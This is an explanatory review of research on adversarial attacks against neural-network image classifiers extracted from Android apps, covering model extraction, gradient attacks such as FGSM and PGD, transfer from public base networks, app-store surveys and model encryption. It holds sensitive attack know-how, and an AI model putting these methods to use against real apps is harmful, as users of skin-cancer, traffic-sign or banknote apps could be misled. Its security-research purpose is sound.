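# Adversarial attacks on deep learning models in real Android apps: what the empirical studies found

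## On-device classifiers, transfer learning and adversarial examples

Many Android apps use a neural network on the phone to recognise what is in a photograph. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the photograph, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer. Since 2021, several research groups have extracted these networks from published apps and measured how often such attacks work.

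One of the cases in *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) is a skin-cancer app. The user photographs a patch of skin, the network assigns the image to a class such as melanoma or nevus (an ordinary mole), and the app either recommends a visit to a dermatologist or reports healthy skin. Huang and Chen extracted the network and altered 50 images of melanoma, and the network misclassified 47 of them. A screenshot of one error shows "Not recognized" as the top label with a score of 0.66, melanoma second with 0.19, and a message that the user has healthy skin. The false reassurance apparently came in part from the app's own code, which treats an unrecognised image as a healthy one. The 47 errors include every wrong label, so some may not have led the app to report healthy skin.

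People act on labels like these. Huang and Chen also attacked other apps that recognise traffic signs or read out the value of banknotes to blind users. Anyone who downloads such an app gets a copy of its network to study. But in *SoK*, a review of the field, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it a strong assumption that an outsider could get an altered picture into somebody else's app, because users normally control the input.

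### How a model gets into an app

A developer trains the network on an ordinary computer, in a framework such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. The network is a sequence of layers, each with numerical weights. During training, the framework computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the correct label. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each weight changes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The attacks described below also use the loss and its gradient, but they change the image instead of the weights.

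The trained network is then converted to a format for the phone, most commonly Google's TFLite (short for TensorFlow Lite, since renamed LiteRT). According to *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024), TensorFlow has its own converter, while a PyTorch network is converted first to ONNX, an exchange format, then to TensorFlow and finally to TFLite. Conversion often includes quantisation, which stores numbers at lower precision, for example by replacing 32-bit decimals with whole numbers from 0 to 255, so that the file is smaller and the phone computes faster.

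The developer places the resulting model file, usually a .tflite file, inside the app file that users download. It contains the model's structure and weights. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) found most such models in the standard folders for assets or raw resources. A separate file in the app often lists the class names, from which an attacker can learn what kind of pictures the model expects.

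When the user takes a photograph, the app resizes it, rescales the pixel values and passes the result to the TFLite runtime, which runs it through the model's layers and returns a score for each class. The runtime computes only this forward pass and has no function for gradients, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Frameworks that do have one cannot compute gradients through the 8-bit operations of a quantised model. An attacker can therefore read every weight in an on-device model but cannot run gradient-based attacks on the file as it stands. Attacks that need only the model's outputs will still run, though they are generally less effective.

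### Starting from a public network

Few app developers train a network from scratch, because it takes a great deal of computing and, above all, labelled pictures. TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository, offers trained networks for free. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021), the first study to attack models taken from Android apps, counted 91 models there. For images, developers usually choose MobileNet, a family of small networks that Google designed for phones. The versions they download have typically been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

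Reusing such a network for a new task is called transfer learning. In one laboratory test, Huang and Chen used 6,149 flower photographs in 102 classes, about 60 per class, which is very few for training a network from scratch. They kept all of MobileNetV2 except its final classifier, trained a new classifier on the flowers, and reached 86% accuracy. The layers that had learned to detect edges, textures and shapes from ImageNet also worked for flowers.

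Suppose the public network, the base network, has N layers. The developer copies the first N − 1 of them with their weights, drops the last one and adds a new classifier for the new classes. What happens next depends on how many of the copied layers the developer freezes, that is, excludes from further training:

- In feature extraction all N − 1 copied layers stay frozen and only the new classifier learns. This suits a small set of pictures and a task close to the original one. The traffic-sign app that Huang and Chen attacked used MobileNetV1 in this way.
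- In partial unfreezing the top layers of the base network train together with the new classifier. The banknote app had 28 retrained layers.
- In full unfreezing every layer trains, with the public weights only as the starting point. The skin-cancer app belongs here.

Unfreezing tends to give better accuracy when the new task differs from the old one and the developer has many pictures. Huang and Chen use "fine-tuning" only for unfreezing, but a broader and more convenient definition covers all three methods. Whether a layer is frozen matters for security because a frozen layer processes an altered image exactly as the same layer in the public network does, so an attack developed on the public network may also work on the app's model.

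### Altering an image with the gradient

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported adversarial examples in deep networks. For every network and image tested, a search found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a definition that fits most later work. Let M be a model and x an image with true class y, which the model classifies correctly, so that M(x) = y. An adversarial example is an image x′ that looks the same as x to a person but for which M(x′) ≠ y. An attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

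"Looks the same" is hard to compute with, so researchers replace it with a limit on the size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change an attacker may make to an image. Its meaning depends on how size is measured. Under the L-infinity norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change every pixel value by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so larger changes to some pixel values leave less room for changes to others.

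The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ is the model's weights, which stay fixed, and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely. If the loss were linear in the image, no other change within the same L-infinity budget would raise it more. The computation takes one backward pass through the network.

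Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, and the arithmetic shows why so small a change can do so much. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for MobileNet. With three colour values per pixel it has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let a linear score be the sum of each input times its weight, let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and let ε be 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Each input, moved in the worst direction, shifts the score by 0.02 times the size of its weight, on average 0.00002. All of them together shift it by

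0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3.0

In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the usual logistic function, shifting the score by 3 can reduce the probability of the correct class from 82% to 18%. The attack achieves this by coordinating small changes across many inputs. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.02 with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score typically shifts by about 0.008, nearly 400 times less.

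For a linear model, the formula gives the worst possible change exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though with a much larger ε of 0.25. They argued that deep networks also behave almost linearly, and that this is the main cause of their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this premise directly. Many networks are built out of linear pieces, and the original image and its FGSM version turned out to lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. That refutes the strict version of the claim. A looser version could still be true, because a function can cross many pieces and still change roughly in a straight line overall. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) still says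 that approximate linearity matches the main observations qualitatively. The sum above therefore illustrates scale and should not be used as a prediction for MobileNet. FGSM works on deep networks whether or not near-linearity is the reason. When Kurakin and colleagues applied it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, even the smallest budget they tried, 2 steps out of 255, roughly halved the accuracy of a standard network.

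Because the loss does bend, one large step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Clip moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues set ε to 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale and used 20 iterations that each moved pixel values by 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalizes this method by projecting the image back to the nearest point in the allowed set after each step. Under L-infinity this amounts to clipping, and under L2 it means shrinking a change that has become too long. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several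 images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They concluded that an attack using gradients alone would probably not do much better, and PGD became a common benchmark.

Readers can't judge how visible a change is from its budget, epsilon, without also knowing the measure and the pixel scale. Huang, Hu and Chen ran FGSM with a budget of 0.02 and an L2 version of PGD with a budget of 12. These budgets are closer than they look, because an L2 change of 12, spread evenly over 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, moves each input by about 0.03.

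All these methods alter the input and leave the app's model file unchanged. Other attacks tamper with the file itself. Wei and colleagues, for example, retrained extracted models to output a chosen label when a picture contained a hidden trigger, then replaced the originals with them.

### What the attacker can use

Researchers classify attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model and can compute gradients on it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which usually takes many queries. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows something about the model but doesn't have full access to it.

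On-device models don't fit neatly into the white-box and black-box categories. Huang and Chen call their attack grey-box because they could read the weights of a TFLite model but could not compute gradients on it. Zhou and colleagues call the same kind of attack indirect white-box, and sometimes black-box. Since the labels vary, it is safer to check which model each study used to compute gradients.

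The early app studies used a surrogate model, a second network that resembles the target and whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker uses the surrogate to create an altered image, then gives that image to the target. If the target also misclassifies it, the adversarial example has transferred. The 2013 report had already found transfer between networks with different numbers of layers or starting weights, and even between networks trained on entirely separate sets of pictures. In each case a "relatively large fraction" of the examples transferred, though well short of all of them. Kurakin and colleagues also demonstrated transfer on a phone. They printed an altered picture of a washing machine and viewed it through the camera, and the app mislabeled it even though they had not used the app's model to make the picture.

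How well an adversarial example transfers depends on how closely the surrogate model resembles the target. Developers' habit of reusing public networks therefore helps attackers. An attacker who identifies the base network of an app's model can download it from the same place the developer did, in a form that, unlike the app's model, lets the attacker compute gradients.

### Two kinds of success rate

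The app studies report success in two ways, and the two figures can differ widely for the same experiment. The per-image rate is the share of altered images that the model misclassifies. It measures the attack best when the model classified every image correctly before the alteration, since otherwise the model's ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. The 94% for the skin-cancer app, 47 images out of 50, is a per-image rate. The per-model or per-app rate is the share of models or apps that the researchers count as successfully attacked, so it depends on their criterion for success.

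Huang, Hu and Chen report both per-app and per-image success rates. They ran 11 kinds of attack on the models of ten apps, with ten images for each model, and state that all ten apps were "successfully attacked". The average per-image success rate was 23%. In one app, which judges whether fruit has gone bad, the model misclassified 4 of 110 altered images, and nine of the 11 attacks never succeeded. In the per-app rate, this app counts the same as one whose skin-cancer model misclassified more than half.

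Huang and Chen likewise report success on 38 of 53 apps, or 71.7%. They counted an attack as successful if the altered images could deceive the app without a person noticing the change, but set no minimum share of images that had to do so. The 15 failures do not necessarily show that the models would have resisted attack. Some of those apps had no file of class names, so the researchers could not choose a class to attack, and for rare tasks such as recognising prostate cancer they could not find enough pictures to build a good surrogate.

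## Counting the models in Android apps (2018 to 2026)

Three research groups have counted the on-device models in published Android apps without attacking them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones*, downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories in June 2018 and again in September. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. The paper gives no download date. Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Smart at what cost?*, downloaded up to 500 of the top free apps in each Google Play category in February 2020 and again in April 2021.

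| Study | Apps examined | Apps counted as using on-device models | Models found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 16,500 (September 2018) | 211 (1.3%) | 176, from 71 apps |
| Sun and colleagues | 46,753 (no date given) | 1,468 (3.1%) | 6,522 |
| Almeida and colleagues | 16,653 (April 2021) | 377 (2.3%) | 1,666, from 342 apps |

These percentages depend heavily on which apps a study examines. Popular apps adopted the technique first. The 211 apps that Xu and colleagues found made up 1.3% of their sample but 11.9% of its downloads. Zhou and colleagues searched 173,905 Google Play apps from 2021 and 2022, including less popular ones, and found TFLite code in only 674 (0.4%).

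### How to find a model in an app file

An Android app file is a zip archive. Researchers unpack it and look for code that runs a model, a model file, or both.

The code that runs a model usually comes from a framework's library, and libraries contain recognisable text. Xu and colleagues noticed that libraries using TensorFlow always contained the string "TF_AllocateTensor". They compiled similar clues for 16 frameworks, added general terms such as "convolution" to catch engines developers had written themselves, and checked the results by hand. This method can find an app even when its model is unreadable. But it can also count an app that includes a library without using it, and it misses frameworks not on the list.

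Sun and colleagues tested their keyword search on 219 apps known to use on-device machine learning. It missed 30, all of which used frameworks that weren't on its list. They report a false-negative rate of 6.8%, but they divided the 30 by all 438 apps in the test, including 219 without machine learning. The search missed 13.7% of the apps it should have found. In a separate check, 3 of 100 flagged apps were false positives. If both rates held for the whole collection, the true total would be around 1,650 apps, not 1,468.

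Model files are hard to recognise by name. *Beyond the Model* (2023) lists .tflite, .tfl and .lite as suffixes for TFLite models, but developers don't have to use any of them. Sun and colleagues checked 100 apps by hand and found 24 that followed no clear naming convention; one file was called "3_class_model". The most common suffix among the model files they found on Google Play was .bin, with 318 cases, and you can tell almost nothing from it about what a file contains. The .tflite suffix came fourth, with 83. Sun and colleagues therefore searched folder names as well, and discarded files of 8 KB or less.

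Almeida and colleagues started from a list of 69 known model formats, then checked each candidate file for its format's signature, a short piece of text at a fixed position ("TFL3" in a TFLite file). This check removes files that are named like models but aren't, although a model with a disguised name might never become a candidate.

Comparing counts from different groups is risky because their methods differ. Almeida and colleagues treat the rise from the 176 models that Xu and colleagues found in 2018 to their own 1,666 as a sign of growth. But Xu and colleagues searched only the assets folder, and only for models from the most popular frameworks, so an unknown part of the ninefold rise comes from better searching. Almeida and colleagues also made two counts with the same tool, and these are a better guide to growth. In just under 14 months, the count rose from 821 models in 236 apps to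 1,666 models in 377 apps.

### Mostly detectors, few classifiers

In September 2018, more apps on Google Play used the full TensorFlow framework (51) than TFLite (31). By April 2021, TFLite accounted for 1,436 of the 1,666 models, or 86%. In apps from the Chinese stores, Sun and colleagues found mainly Caffe, an older framework, and Parrots, which belongs to the face-recognition company SenseTime. An attack developed for TFLite models therefore covered most readable models on Google Play in 2021, but few of those in the Chinese apps.

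Three of the researchers working with Almeida examined each model's name, layers, inputs and outputs to find out what it did, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They identified the purpose of 1,531 models, of which 1,495 processed images. More than half of these, 788, were object detectors, which locate things in a picture. Another 197 detected faces, 192 traced contours and 185 read text. Only 7 were image classifiers, and 14 more were listed under "object recognition".

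The skin-cancer, traffic-sign and banknote models that Huang and Chen attacked belong with these 21, if anywhere. The pattern is similar in the earlier survey, where 97 of the 211 apps used deep learning to beautify photographs and 11 used it for image classification. In the collection dominated by Chinese apps, 872 of 1,468 used liveness detection, which checks that a living person, not a photograph of one, is in front of the camera.

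So the total number of on-device models is a poor estimate of how many apps the classifier attacks could affect. Detectors may share a base network with classifiers, since MobileNet variants turned up in several kinds of vision model, but a success rate measured on classifiers doesn't necessarily apply to detectors.

### Copies, relatives and public networks

Many of the models are copies of each other. Almeida and colleagues computed checksums (short codes that are the same for identical files) for every model and its weights, and found that only 318 of the 1,666 models were distinct. That is the better measure of the variety of models in use, but the number exposed to attack is closer to 1,666, because an altered image that fools one copy should also fool the others if the apps prepare the image in the same way.

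The same study looked for fine-tuning by comparing models' checksums layer by layer. Among the distinct models, 9.02% shared at least a fifth of their weights with another model, and 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers. The researchers inferred from this that developers commonly take a public network and retrain its last layers.

The percentages come to roughly 29 and 13 models, which is a small basis for that conclusion. On the other hand, the method would miss many fine-tuned models, so the 9% is better read as a minimum. It compared the app models with each other and not with the public networks, so it counted a fine-tuned model only if another app contained a close relative. A checksum also changes when a single weight does, so fine-tuning with every layer unfrozen can leave no layer identical to the original. Such a model would look as if its developer had trained it from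 scratch.

Neither of the other surveys measured the reuse of public networks. Sun and colleagues did find heavy reuse of encrypted models, only 22% of which were unique to one app, and one SenseTime liveness model appeared in 81 apps. But app developers license such models from commercial vendors, and an attacker can't download the original from a public repository. (Some of the developers may not have had a licence either: the researchers found 60 cases of different companies using the same one.)

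### The 41% and the 66%

Xu and colleagues could determine whether 120 models were protected. Developers had obfuscated 47 of them (39.2%) by removing meaningful text such as layer names. Of those 47, 23 were also encrypted, which here includes models in a custom format that the framework's own software could not read. The remaining 73 models (61%) had neither protection.

Sun and colleagues thought this definition was too loose, so they measured entropy instead, which is how random a file's bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score very close to 8, while most unencrypted model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Compressed files can also score high, so the researchers excluded them by file type. By this measure, 602 of the 1,468 machine-learning apps did not encrypt their models, which is the source of the often-quoted 41%.

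*LLMAID* (2025), a later paper on identifying AI in apps, reports the finding as 41% of Android apps, but the 602 apps are about 1.3% of those collected. The unprotected share also differed widely between stores. On 360 Mobile Assistant, 66% of the machine-learning apps encrypted their models, but on Google Play only 47 of 178 did, leaving 74% unprotected. The Google Play figure is more relevant to attacks on apps from that store. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) were unprotected, though the original paper gives the share as 77%.

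The other well-known figure, that models can still be extracted from 66% of protected apps, comes from a much smaller test. Of the 866 apps that seemed to encrypt their models, the researchers tested 82. They tried to run each app on a phone and copy the model from memory after the app had decrypted it. They could not reach the copying step with 53 of the apps, for reasons that included apps that would not install and loan apps that required a local bank account. They obtained 18 models from the remaining 29 apps, which is 62% of those apps, not 66%, and 22% of the 82 they tried.

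The 82 were not a random sample either, since the researchers favoured widely used models when choosing among the Chinese apps. The 62% is therefore how often a simple method worked once the model was running, and it can't be applied to all 866. Still, 347 apps used the same 18 models with the same protection. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tried the method on several apps with encrypted models, and it failed on nearly half of the models, roughly in line with the original result.

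### What a search of app files misses

Encryption affects the counts as well as the attacks. The 1,666 models counted in 2021 exclude encrypted ones, because an encrypted file has no readable signature. In 35 of the 377 apps, the researchers found a machine-learning library but no model they could extract. The gap was far wider in 2018, when researchers extracted models from only 71 of 211 apps. The breakdowns by task and framework therefore cover only readable models, which may differ from the rest. For instance, a vendor selling face recognition has more reason to encrypt its model than a developer using a free network.

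Some apps download their models after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps with a library but no model file, and concluded that they must download their models later. Some may instead have contained a model that the search missed, or an unused library. Almeida and colleagues checked the extra files that Google Play can deliver and found no models there, but they did not track files from developers' own servers.

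An app can also use a network without containing a model file. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes compilers that turn a network's layers and weights into machine code, which a search for .tflite files would miss. Or the app can call a model built into the operating system. Android 9, released in 2018, already had a small network that finds items in text and turns them into links. This network does not appear in the files of the apps that use it.

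### Since 2021

The largest later survey is *An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (2022), which identified 56,682 AI apps among 7,259,232 in AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. That is 0.8%, but the AI apps include some that send their data to a cloud AI service, so the figure is not a count of on-device models. Among apps with a single framework, TFLite was the most common. More recent studies have tended to collect apps for a particular experiment. *THEMIS*, for example, tested a way of watermarking models to protect them against theft, using 403 deep-learning apps from Google Play.

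TFLite is now called LiteRT, but a search by file suffix can still find its models, since the *SoK* review by Huang and colleagues lists .tflite as the LiteRT format. Zhou and colleagues chose their candidate apps by searching the code for TensorFlow's name, which could miss apps if newer libraries drop the name. The *SoK* review also lists .pte, the format of the ExecuTorch framework, which the 2018 survey did not cover.

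Language models are harder to count this way. Google now offers two versions of its Gemma 4 model for phones, and *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) assembled 149 Android apps with at least one language-model component. Those apps came from GitHub, where developers publish source code, so they can't be used to estimate how common such components are in an app store. The components also may not run on the phone.

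Size alone makes a local language model hard to find in an app file. A model with a billion weights needs about 500 MB even at half a byte per weight, while the limit for the main app file was 100 MB when Almeida and colleagues described it in 2021. Such a model would probably have to be downloaded separately or come with the operating system, so a search of the app file would miss it.

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 count of fine-tuned image classifiers in store apps, and no crawl that measured how many apps have moved to LiteRT or to models shared through the operating system. The latest survey described here that counted image classifiers separately is from April 2021, and it found seven.

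## Why a fine-tuned model inherits its base network's weaknesses (2018 onward)

Call the copied layers of a fine-tuned model h and its new classifier, or head, g. The copied layers turn an image x into a list of numbers, its features h(x), and the head turns those features into a label:

M(x) = g(h(x))

The head receives only the features that the base network computes from an image, so it gives two images with the same features the same label, however different they look to a person.

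Suppose the developer used feature extraction, so that h is the same as in the public network. An attacker takes an image x, picks a guide image t from another class, and alters x slightly into x′ until h(x′) = h(t). Then

g(h(x′)) = g(h(t))

for every possible head g. In a skin-cancer app built this way, a photograph of a melanoma with the features of an ordinary mole would get whatever label the mole gets. The head could have two classes or a thousand, and the developer could have trained it on private pictures. The attacker doesn't need to know, because the equation holds whatever g is.

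The attacker needs a guide image t that the head labels differently from x, because matching the features of two images with the same label would not change the prediction.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* and built an attack on it. The argument also holds for networks such as ResNet50, which have shortcut connections that skip layers, if each block of layers is treated as a single step. A change too small to notice can rarely make h(x′) exactly equal to h(t), so the attack minimizes the distance between them within the perturbation budget, using the gradient of that distance computed on the public network.

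### When retraining moves the features

If the developer unfreezes some of the copied layers, the app's features no longer equal the public ones. Write h₀ for the features of the base network and h₁ for those of the tuned model. Suppose retraining moves no image's feature vector by more than D, and the attack has matched the two images on the base network to within η (eta):

‖h₁(z) − h₀(z)‖ ≤ D for every image z

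‖h₀(x′) − h₀(t)‖ ≤ η

To get from h₁(x′) to h₁(t), one can go by way of h₀(x′) and h₀(t). The three steps have lengths of at most D, η and D, and the direct route can't be longer than the detour:

‖h₁(x′) − h₁(t)‖ ≤ η + 2D

How large a mismatch the attack can tolerate depends on the head. A linear head gives class k the score w_k · h₁(x) + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. Let the tuned model put the guide image in class a, and let m be the margin by which a's score exceeds that of another class b. Replacing t with x′ can reduce this margin by at most the length of w_a − w_b times the mismatch. Class a therefore stays ahead of b if

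m > ‖w_a − w_b‖ · (η + 2D)

A targeted attack succeeds if this holds against every other class. An untargeted attack needs it to hold only against the true class of x, because any wrong label is enough.

With a margin of 3, a weight difference of length 1 and η = 0.5, the condition becomes 3 > 0.5 + 2D, so the attack is certain to succeed if D is below 1.25. If D is 1, the mismatch is at most 2.5 and class a keeps a lead of at least 0.5. If the weight difference has length 2 instead, the attack is certain to succeed only if D is below 0.5.

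The condition assumes the worst at every step, so it is sufficient but not necessary. When D is above 1.25, the attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it still can. Retraining might move both feature vectors by 10 in the same direction, which would leave the mismatch at 0.5. The mismatch might also lie in a direction that hardly affects the scores. And an untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, even if it isn't the guide image's.

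According to Rezaei and Liu's survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), the main assumption behind such attacks is that the tuned model's feature layers are "not significantly different" from the public ones. The bound makes that difference measurable. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) analyses a related effect in video models, where changed weights and a new head alter the direction the attack should move the input at each step.

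### Matching another picture's features

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on four models, each tuned with the method that gave the best accuracy for its task. They built the face model, for example, by tuning VGG-Face, a public network trained on 2.6 million pictures, to recognise 65 new people. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 random pairs of source and guide images, and untargeted attacks on 1,000 source images with five possible guides each. The model had classified every source image correctly before it was altered.

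| Task | Base network | Frozen layers | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet50 | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The rates fall as developers freeze fewer layers, as the argument predicts. But four models are a weak test, because the task and the perturbation budget also change from row to row, and the base network differs between some rows. The paper gives the traffic-sign budget as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another. The 100% rate for irises is not evidence of inheritance, because that model was so sensitive to noise that untargeted attacks worked almost every time, whichever layer they aimed at.

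The researchers also kept the model the same and varied the layer whose features the attack tried to match, which is a better test. On the traffic-sign model, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. The developer's retraining had changed the features after that layer. Features from earlier layers describe lines and edges, and a small alteration can't easily give one picture the edges of another. In the bound, η shrinks with depth while D grows, and the attack works best where the two together are smallest. On the face model, aiming at layer 13 or deeper succeeded more than 88% of the time, but aiming at layer 10 succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

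Unfreezing every layer doesn't necessarily change the features much. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial that tunes ResNet18, another ImageNet network, to tell ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the head had been trained, and 87.4% when every layer had. They attribute this to brief training at a low learning rate, which probably left the weights close to where they started, but they infer this from the training settings and report no measurement of the drift. With only two classes, any error also counts as a hit on the chosen class, so the 87.4% should be compared with the 37.25% for flowers, not with the 1.1%. A developer who unfreezes every layer and trains briefly may get a model nearly as vulnerable as one with frozen layers.

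The researchers came closest to testing the effect of feature drift directly when they retrained the face model with every layer unfrozen and required its features to differ from the base network's by a minimum distance. The success rate of targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen label, fell from 92.6% to 30.87%. Untargeted attacks, which only need to cause an error, still succeeded 91.45% of the time, down from 100%. The model's accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69%.

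Huang and Chen later varied the tuning method in models built to resemble those in apps.

### Attacks that know only the base network

The attacker in these experiments needed pictures from the target's classes as guides. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, needed no such pictures. They too built face recognisers on VGG-Face, which gives each image 4,096 features. The attack creates an image in which one feature has a value of 1,000, which is very large, and all the others are zero or less. A linear head then gives the highest score, by a wide margin, to the class with the largest weight on that feature. The attacker doesn't know which class that will be, but can prepare a set of such images once and try them on any model with the same base network.

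Models that recognised five people matched 87.82% of the attack images to one of those people with a confidence above 99%. With twenty people, the rate was 79.16%. The models matched 12.60% of photographs of strangers with the same confidence, so most of the effect came from the attack rather than from a tendency to match any face. Retraining more of the copied layers made the attack less effective, though it still worked. Using three new layers instead of one made little difference, with a rate of 85.67%.

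The attacker may change these images without limit, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far. Many began as a blank image. Their features are also far outside the normal range. The largest feature value of an ordinary face averaged about 24, and the highest the researchers saw was 47. When they limited the attack to feature values of at most 50, it almost never worked. The experiment confirms that an attacker can control an unknown head through known features, but not that a slight alteration is enough. A person might well notice something wrong with the picture, so the attack suits a face login, where no one may be looking.

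Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, kept the alteration small. They took a network trained on ImageNet, froze it and trained a new head on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attacker knew the base network but not the ten classes, or even that there were ten. For each picture, the attack took the ImageNet classes that the base network ranked highest, chose one other than the first, and used PGD to push the picture towards it. The chosen class didn't have to make sense for the picture, because the attack used it only to set a direction in which to change the features.

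With a budget of 8 steps out of 255 for each pixel value, the target's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so noise alone accounts for about half of the increase. A per-image rate computed without this comparison would have credited the attack with errors that any disturbance of that size would have caused. (The paper calls the network ResNet50 in one sentence and ResNet18 soon after, although it states that the attacker and the target used the same one.)

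Wang and colleagues had reported an apparently opposite result. They ran a standard white-box attack on the base networks, so that each altered image crossed a boundary between two of the base network's classes. Fewer than 0.3% of these images fooled the tuned models, which they attribute to the new head drawing its boundaries in different places. Their result may differ from that of Abdelkader and colleagues because the two attacks move the features by different amounts. An attack that minimizes the change can stop just past the old boundary, whereas PGD continues for as long as the budget allows. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same model. Still, the low figure shows that an adversarial example for the base network does not automatically fool the tuned model. The attack has to disturb features that the new head also uses.

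### One perturbation made before the tuning

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, asked whether an attacker could prepare a single perturbation before a network was fine-tuned and add it to every picture. They compared the weights of several networks before and after fine-tuning and found that the layers nearest the input changed least. Those layers respond to edges and textures, which all photographs contain. They therefore searched for a single perturbation that makes the first layer's outputs as large as possible.

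Wang and colleagues had the least success at this layer, but they were attempting the harder task of giving one picture the early features of another specific picture. Ban and Dong only needed to disrupt the early features, and the disruption carried over to the tuned model because retraining had hardly changed those layers.

They tested the method on ten tasks with ResNet101, a larger relative of ResNet50, and allowed each pixel value to change by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 steps out of 255. The best version gave an average error rate of 72.20%. A well-known older method for finding one pattern that works on many pictures reached 43.86%, and an improved variant reached 59.34%. They report an average of 67.10% for their second-best version, but its ten figures average 71.9%, so the last refinement, which adds random noise during the search, gained about 0.3 points rather than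 the five implied by the reported average.

The average combines very different error rates, including 94.99% on pet breeds, 14.60% on CIFAR-10 and 11.40% on house numbers. These figures include the model's ordinary mistakes, which could be numerous on difficult tasks. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method was tested on the same tuned models. The researchers measured each perturbation at four stages of its creation and reported the best result.

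Later papers covered more cases. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) looks for a single perturbation or patch that misleads any classifier built on a given public network, whether or not the user retrains the copied layers. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies vision transformers, a newer type of network, and includes models whose developers retrained every weight. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model gives the label the attacker intended. This is useful because random noise can cause errors but will seldom cause a particular one.

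### Would the images have transferred anyway?

Researchers had known since 2013 that adversarial examples also transfer between networks that share no weights. A fine-tuned model usually has the same architecture as its base network, and the two may have learned from similar images. Perhaps an attacker could do just as well with any network of the same architecture, in which case the copied weights would matter little.

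Abdelkader and colleagues provide some support for this view. They trained several ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, then computed altered images on one network and tested them on another. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255, ordinary PGD reduced the second network's accuracy to 11.01%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy fell to 29.91% even when the second network was a MobileNetV2. With changes limited to 1/255, the ResNet18 networks still classified 85.75% of the images correctly. All these networks had learned the same ten classes from the same images, whereas a base network and an app's model normally have different tasks, so transfer between unrelated app models may well be weaker.

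The success of feature attacks on tuned models doesn't prove inheritance, because part of it could come from a general advantage of attacking features instead of final scores. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) gives the example of an image computed on ResNet18 that failed to fool other networks. A version reworked using an intermediate layer fooled more of them.

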